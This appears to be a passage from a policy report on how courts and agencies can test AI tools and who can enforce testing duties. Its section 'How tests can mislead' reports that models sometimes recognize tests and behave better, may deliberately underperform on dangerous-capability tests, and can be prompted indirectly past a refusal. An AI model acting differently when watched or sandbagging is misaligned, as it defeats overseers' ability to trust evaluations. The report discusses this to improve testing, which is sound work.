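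Federal agencies have begun to share testing through USAi, a platform where they can try AI models from several companies. The General Services Administration (GSA) launched it in August 2025 and runs it. According to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026), more than 25 agencies were using it by June, and GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA introduced a platform fee on top of the cost of use. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer justifies the price by saying that GSA handles buying and testing, so agencies don't end up solving the same problems repeatedly in different ways.

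In March 2026 GSA agreed to work on testing with the federal government's AI testing center, part of the standards agency NIST. GSA said that the center would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work, and that the two would write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that they planned tools for measuring performance after an agency starts using a system. Experts would design the tests and each agency would run them on its own work, which is close to the division of labor a group of courts would want.

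But USAi mainly helps agencies compare general models. Veterans Affairs could learn something from the results about the model behind a disability claims tool, but little about what the vendor had built on top of it. GSA is also not a neutral tester, since it charges for the platform and wants agencies to adopt AI quickly.

### Asking the vendor

Local governments have worked together more on questioning AI vendors than on testing their tools. When staff in San José, California, asked companies how their products used data, the companies hesitated to answer, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other cities had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. In March 2024 it published templates that any agency could use. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) singled out two of them, a set of standard contract clauses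 and an AI FactSheet that vendors fill in, as critical to reforming how governments buy AI. By 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies, according to Macasero's *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*.

The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, testing and intended use. Hundreds of vendors have completed one, and the coalition keeps a registry that agencies can search. The FactSheet helps a county clerk, who doesn't have to know what to ask.

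*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works by reviewing 39 completed FactSheets and interviewing 19 people at vendors and public agencies for about 20 hours in total. Agencies wanted to use the FactSheets to assess risk and check compliance. Vendors often treated them as marketing or a minor obligation, and worried about lawsuits and about competitors reading their answers. As a result, the answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that an agency would need. The coalition's review mostly checks that a vendor has answered every question, and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate.

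The study is small, and its vendors chose to take part, so they are probably more open than most. Kuehnert and colleagues still see value in FactSheets as a way to start a conversation, if testing or an outside evaluation follows. A court could take the accuracy figure from a FactSheet and ask the vendor how many files it came from, who marked them and what counted as an error. A figure of 99 percent based on 50 files would be weak evidence of accuracy.

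San José is turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation. It plans to raise money from events, training and private-sector sponsorship. Sponsorship would be awkward if the coalition ever tested products, because the sponsors could include the companies that make them. By the arithmetic above, $150,000 would pay clerks to mark 3,000 files five times, so a modest fund from member governments might be enough for a first shared test.

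### National testing bodies

The US testing center that works with GSA is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. Developers have voluntarily shared details of their models with it since the Biden administration. That gives it access no court could get, and its findings about a model would apply to every tool built on that model.

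The US center for AI safety has a poor record in 2026, mostly for reasons outside its control. The Commerce Department hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others think closer ties could bring the center more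 prominence and money.

The new federal framework for testing models is just as closed. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the framework but did not release the document, the measures testers would use or a start date, as Sherri Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In November the administration refused to release key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them, according to The Information. Security may justify keeping some results secret, such as exactly how a model breaks into a network, but a court can't act on test results if it can't see any of them.

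Some public testing continues. In July NIST announced a platform that evaluates companies' models using data they can't get elsewhere (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, 2026). Of these, only public safety is close to a court's work. A House committee has also advanced a bill to write the testing center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make it harder for an administration to close the center, but wouldn't by itself require the center to publish anything.

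Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, usually with the developer's cooperation. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It gives away Inspect, its testing software, which a state court system could use to automate its own tests. The institute has far more money than the US center and publishes much of its research. But it tests underlying models, not court software, and no national body seems likely to examine every product a county might buy.

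### Private assessors and California's audit laws

Private assessors could fill some of the gap between a national body and a county clerk. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge how risky a model would be in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). But independent assessors are hard to find in this industry. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. A benchmark from a company with such ties can still be sound, but outsiders have more reason to check it.

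California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws setting rules for this market on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first, SB 813, makes the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for certifying assessors. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and operates independently of the companies it assesses. It must also set up procedures for suspending an organization for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

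The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must give the client a signed report and may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because they already answer to their own board.

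SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to undergo an audit, and its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in a California State Senate press release. Illinois went further in July with a law that requires major developers to have an independent audit every year, but it does not require a court that buys their models indirectly to arrange its own audit.

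The California legislature weakened both bills before passing them. Under an early draft of SB 813, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could issue a favorable report and join the company immediately afterward.

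The company being assessed can also pay the assessor. SB 813 allows payment at market rates as long as it doesn't depend on the result, but an assessor still has a reason to please a client who may come back next year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies, which issuers of securities pay, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. A group of courts could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing and paying the assessor itself and adding the cost to the vendor's contract.

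The software industry disagreed about the laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly meets this objection by directing the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and accept similar reports prepared for other purposes. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for national safety requirements based on capability.

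The laws may matter less to a court than their titles suggest. A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes a system needs to comply with state law. A firm that only ran 300 files through a bail tool and counted the mistakes might not be doing a covered audit, and might not have to register. A covered audit could also find that a vendor had excellent procedures without examining how its tool handled scanned forms in one county.

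Running the registry will also cost money. The Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals the annual budget of the federal testing center, but the money would pay for supervising testers, not for testing. The expense could be worthwhile if the registry makes auditors trustworthy enough for thousands of buyers to rely on, provided those buyers want audits.

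### How tests can mislead

Even a skilled, independent assessor can get a wrong answer, partly because a test may not draw out what a model can do. Suppose an assessor types "Should I release this defendant?" into the bail tool's chat window and the tool declines to answer. The assessor might conclude that it can't give bail advice. But a judge who asks it to "list the strongest reasons for detention, then say which side has the better case" may get a recommendation. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the tester tried only a few times.

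Scores can also be too high because the model has seen the test before. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published test questions and answers. To check for this, researchers wrote new questions of the same kind and difficulty as a well-known test, and some models did noticeably worse on them. A school that tested an AI tutor on last year's published state exam could get an inflated score for this reason. Bail files are mostly safer because they aren't online, but a famous case might be. The court can use files that it opened after the developer finished collecting training data, and it should keep them from the vendor, as OMB tells federal agencies to do. A shared office that reused the same 12,000 files would eventually have the same problem, so it should replace some of them each round.

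A model may also recognize that someone is testing it. Developers and outside testers have reported that recent models sometimes write, in their reasoning before answering, that a situation looks like a test, and that some behave better when they write this. Such remarks seem to have become more common as models have improved. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, though so far the evidence for this comes largely from experiments designed to look for it.

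A model's ability to recognize a test probably matters little for the accuracy of a bail summary, since the model has no evident reason to summarize a test file differently from a real one. It matters more for tools that can act. Suppose a state office wants to know whether a tool with read-only access to court records will stay within that limit. It builds a fake database in which every defendant is called John Doe and every birthday is January 1. The tool behaves perfectly, but the office can't tell whether it would do the same with real records or behaved well only because the database was obviously fake.

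A court can make a test harder for a tool to recognize by running the tool on live files for a month without showing anyone its output, as British screening services did with mammography software. This works for summaries and recommendations, but nobody should test a tool by letting it alter live records. Testing that ability requires a realistic copy of the records system and people who can read the model's reasoning, which may still leave out what matters. The developer can do this most easily, and a national body can do it if the developer gives it enough access. A court can only insist on seeing the result before it lets the tool act.

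## Who can enforce the duty

If the county court never tests its bail tool, or ignores the errors it finds, the duty changes nothing unless someone outside the court can find out and make it act. New York City has come closest to trying an enforceable duty of this kind. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law puts the duty on the employers that use the software, although most of them rent it from vendors.

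### Local Law 144

The law covers city agencies and private employers in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but the city set no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with this law.

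*Null Compliance* (2024) measured what a job seeker could find out about 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the students had missed anything. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

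Nobody can tell whether this apparent mass disobedience is real, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

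Among the 267 sampled employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or thinks its managers don't rely on the score enough for the law to apply. The researchers call this "null compliance". The compliance rate would be 70 percent if 20 of the employers used a covered tool, and 7 percent if 200 did.

The audits that employers did post had suspiciously good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Not posting can make sense for an employer, because a bad ratio on a public website is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while the penalty for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and applies only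 if the city notices.

New York City rarely noticed violations of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law in its first two years. The auditors interviewed officials, read policies and complaint records, and made test calls to the city's 311 hotline. Of those calls, 75 percent never reached the DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

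The DCWP had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city had checked only companies that had published their audits.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mostly on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to research why so few people complained or to create a process for finding breaches without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to look for breaches, while the Comptroller concluded that it could do so and rarely did.

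Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The New York City Comptroller also credits the department with strengthening its sick leave enforcement after an audit criticized it.

A law for courts could avoid the problem of silence by tying the duty to something outsiders can see. It could cover any software that scores or summarizes defendants, however much judges say they rely on it. It could also require every court to publish a list of its tools or state that it has none. A court that did neither would be in breach.

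### Regulators and fines on public bodies

Regulators learn of breaches from complaints, inspections and the reports institutions must file. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who thinks an institution has broken the rules can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can demand documents and have a dangerous tool withdrawn. A deployer that neglects its Article 26 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

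Public bodies may escape the fines. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) explains that the act lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine its own public authorities, so a court in one country could be fined for a breach that brings no fine in another. The act as adopted also doesn't list failure to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment among the breaches that carry these fines, so a member state that wants to penalize a court for never writing one has to set the penalty itself.

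EU data protection law also lets member states decide whether their public authorities can be fined. Germany exempts them, while Sweden and the Netherlands allow fines. In 2019 the Swedish regulator fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, for taking attendance with facial recognition. In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for misusing the nationality data of parents who claimed childcare benefits.

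The Dutch fine moved money from one part of the state to another, and was tiny compared with the compensation the state offered those parents. The AI Act lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine the EU's own institutions, but according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the money similarly goes to the EU's general budget, and a fine must not affect the institution's effective operation. Fines can still embarrass officials and use up money they had planned to spend on other things.

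Regulators have little experience enforcing such duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found no announced enforcement action under the EU AI Act by early 2026, although the act's bans on certain uses had been enforceable since August 2025. It also reports that all 27 member states had designated authorities, but Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) counted only a few that had, and found a national AI law in place only in Denmark, Finland and Italy. Germany published its law on July 28, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

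The act also forbids market surveillance authorities from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity. A regulator could probably still ask a court's administrators for the bail tool's logs, but it couldn't tell a judge to reconsider a detention.

### Attorneys general, inspectors general and auditors

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce many AI laws. They learn of breaches from complaints and news reports, can demand documents, and can sue for penalties. They are better suited to enforcing the duty against vendors than against public bodies, because an attorney general usually defends the state's own agencies in court.

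State attorneys general can help deploying institutions by investigating AI vendors, as Texas showed in 2024. Its attorney general investigated Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarizes patient records and advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence, a company would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error, so no single hospital could have checked the claim. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed in a settlement to describe its products' accuracy honestly.

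Federal inspectors general work inside agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can read internal files and subpoena contractors without waiting for a complaint, but they can only recommend changes. In January 2025 the inspector general at Homeland Security reported that the department had taken steps to govern its AI and needed to do more. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and removed about 17 that month.

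State auditors can reach many bodies that federal inspectors can't. Besides auditing the hiring law, the New York State Comptroller examined AI at four state agencies, including the prisons and the motor vehicles department. None regularly audited its AI for accuracy or bias, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*.

The Comptroller had also audited New York City's agencies in 2023 and checked on them again this year. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. It had set up a steering committee and begun risk assessments, but agencies took part voluntarily and reported their own tools. The city still lacked a complete inventory and a formal process for public complaints. A city law required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June.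 City Hall said in July that the budget had six positions for the office, but had announced nothing further by August.

### Lawsuits and immunity

People harmed by an AI tool can sue, but US law shields public bodies from many claims for money. Judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings, even careless ones. States are immune from most damages suits in federal court. Counties, cities and most school districts are not immune, but a plaintiff who claims a violation of constitutional rights must show that a policy or custom caused the harm. One clerk's mistake would not prove that. Individual officials don't have to pay unless they broke clearly established law.

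The tool's maker may also escape liability. In 2017, a man New Jersey had released before trial killed Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that created the risk score the state's judges used. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected her claim because the score was not a "product" under the state's product liability law.

*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes two lawsuits over hiring tools that are testing vendors' liability in other ways. One concerns whether a vendor can face discrimination claims, and the other whether a vendor's scores count as consumer reports, which have their own disclosure rules. *Pramana* (2026) treats a 2023 case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup as establishing that existing discrimination law covers AI hiring tools, but iTutorGroup settled, so no court ruled on the point.

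Immunity blocks court orders far less often than it blocks damages. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and some lost many hours of help. The state's Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the agency from applying the algorithm to the people who had sued, because the agency had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. In 2018 a judge struck down the rule that had adopted the algorithm. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate, which would have taken experts and years of data.

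Houston's school district rated teachers with a vendor's secret formula and used the ratings to justify dismissals. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take a due-process claim to trial because they couldn't check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

A British ruling comes closest to a duty of local validation. In 2020 the Court of Appeal decided that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor had kept its training data confidential, but the judges held that this didn't excuse the police. The equality duty applies only to public bodies, so immunity was no obstacle.

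These cases needed plaintiffs who knew that software had affected them and lawyers willing to represent them. A defendant who spends three days in jail after a faulty summary usually won't know about the summary, and the detention will end long before any court could rule on it.

### Accreditors and funders

An accreditor learns about an institution from paperwork and periodic visits, and its power depends on what the institution would lose without accreditation. US colleges need accreditation for their students to receive federal aid, so a college would take questions from its accreditor about admissions software seriously. Hospitals care about the Joint Commission's approval for similar reasons. No accreditor has similar power over courts or election offices.

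Funders can attach conditions to their money, even when it goes to public bodies that nobody can fine. The penalty for breaking a condition has to be small enough that the funder will impose it. The US Education Department can withdraw all its funding from a school that violates the federal law on student records, but it doesn't appear ever to have done so in half a century, because the students would suffer most. By contrast, schools that want federal discounts on internet access must certify that they filter harmful content, and a school that won't certify loses only the discount.

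A state could treat AI tools in the same way. If a court's bail tool cost $40,000 a year and the state paid half, the state could withhold its $20,000 until the court sent in its test results, and the court would stay open. A little evidence from outside AI suggests this works. The New York City Comptroller called on the city to withhold funds from a business district that had ignored an audit, and the district later signed its first contract with the city since 2019.

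### Which levers work on which institution

Penalties come after the harm, and taxpayers often pay them. Stopping the tool protects the next defendant, but few laws provide for it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm by AI and analyzed 1,213 of them. In about 80 percent of these, nobody stopped the system. For informational, economic and societal harms, the main obstacle was a lack of legal or institutional authority to stop it. The models may have misclassified some incidents, but the pattern fits a bail tool, which any administrator could switch off quickly if someone were responsible for that decision.

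Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to suspend an AI tool when they have reason to think it is dangerous. A US law could also give this job to a state court administrator, with a rule such as suspending the tool after four errors in a sample of 300 files. The court would have to keep enough staff to work without the tool, or nobody would be willing to suspend it.

Voiding a decision helps the person it harmed and can end a whole scheme. From 2017 an Australian tribunal overturned individual Robodebt debts, but the government didn't appeal, the decisions weren't public, and officials kept using the same method. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful, and that month it stopped relying on averaged income alone. Most of the repayments to other people followed from that concession.

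If a faulty bail tool had been wrong in 50 of 5,000 cases, a judge could order the county to recheck all 5,000 files, since voiding every decision made with the tool would be excessive. At 20 minutes a file and $30 an hour, the recheck would cost $50,000, and only the affected defendants would need new hearings.

Contract terms let the institution pass some of these costs to the vendor. Vendors often limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the county had to pay $300,000 because its jail held the wrong person for weeks, a vendor charging $40,000 a year would cover at most $40,000 of it. The county could ask for a higher limit, but a small buyer would probably do better to insist on terms that cost the vendor little unless its tool is bad:

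- the county pays part of the fee only after the tool passes a test on its own files;
- payment stops while the tool is suspended;
- the vendor reports errors found by any customer to all of them;
- the vendor explains a score to the person it affects, or the county may not use the score.

The last term would have prevented the Houston lawsuit. None of these terms helps if the county never uses its rights, and an outsider usually can't enforce a contract between the county and its vendor.

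The levers that work best differ by institution, as the table shows.

| Institution | What is likely to work | What is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A higher court or the state's judicial administration suspends the tool; an appeal overturns a ruling | Damages against a judge; fines that the county pays |
| Government agency | A court orders it to stop and reopen decisions; an auditor publishes errors and checks again | A report with no follow-up; fines paid from one public budget to another |
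| Election office | A court order before the vote, such as restoring voters to the rolls | Any remedy that arrives after the election |
| School district | Conditions on specific funds; contract terms negotiated by the state; due-process claims by staff or students | A threat to withdraw all its funding |

Timing matters most in elections. In October 2024 a federal judge ordered Virginia to restore about 1,600 registrations that the state had canceled too close to the election. The Supreme Court suspended the order six days before the vote. If a tool wrongly removes a voter, a lawsuit can help for perhaps a few weeks, so an election office also needs a remedy that doesn't require a judge's approval, such as a provisional ballot.

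### Governments as enforcers against themselves

The main argument against relying on any of these enforcers is that government would be policing itself. Local Law 144 covers New York City's own agencies, so a city department would have to enforce it against other agencies under a mayor who is responsible for both. A legislature that saves money by replacing some of a court's clerks with software also sets the budget of whoever inspects the court. Officials who publicly announced a tool have reason not to look for its failures.

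This pressure affects self-assessment most. Federal agencies have little need for the waivers in M-25-21 because they can decide for themselves that a tool isn't high-impact. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, Karanicolas (2024) argues that risk assessments depend heavily on the spirit in which agencies carry them out. Karanicolas also recommends planning in advance how to retire a failing system, since an agency that has spent its budget on one will be reluctant to give it up.

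The record includes some successes. In New York, the strongest findings came from an audit of the city by a state official elected separately from the mayor. In Arkansas, judges ruled against their own state. In both cases, neither the enforcer's job nor its budget depended on the body it was checking. An elected auditor may exaggerate a rival's failings, but others can check the findings if the auditor publishes the files and the method.

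Independent enforcers still need enough money to make inspection likely. Curl and Rozenshtein list the certainty of a penalty, as opposed to its severity, among the things lawmakers should weigh. If a state with 400 courts inspects ten a year, each court can expect a visit about once every 40 years, and even a large penalty will seem remote. Inspecting 80 a year would shorten the interval to five years. If each visit took an inspector 50 hours to rerun a sample of files and interview staff, 80 visits would take 4,000 hours, or about a year's work for two people.

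Defense lawyers could do some of this checking if the law required the court to tell each defendant about the tool and keep the summary the judge read. They would compare that summary with the file in the cases where an error matters most. But many are public defenders, whose budgets often come from the same county or state that bought the tool.
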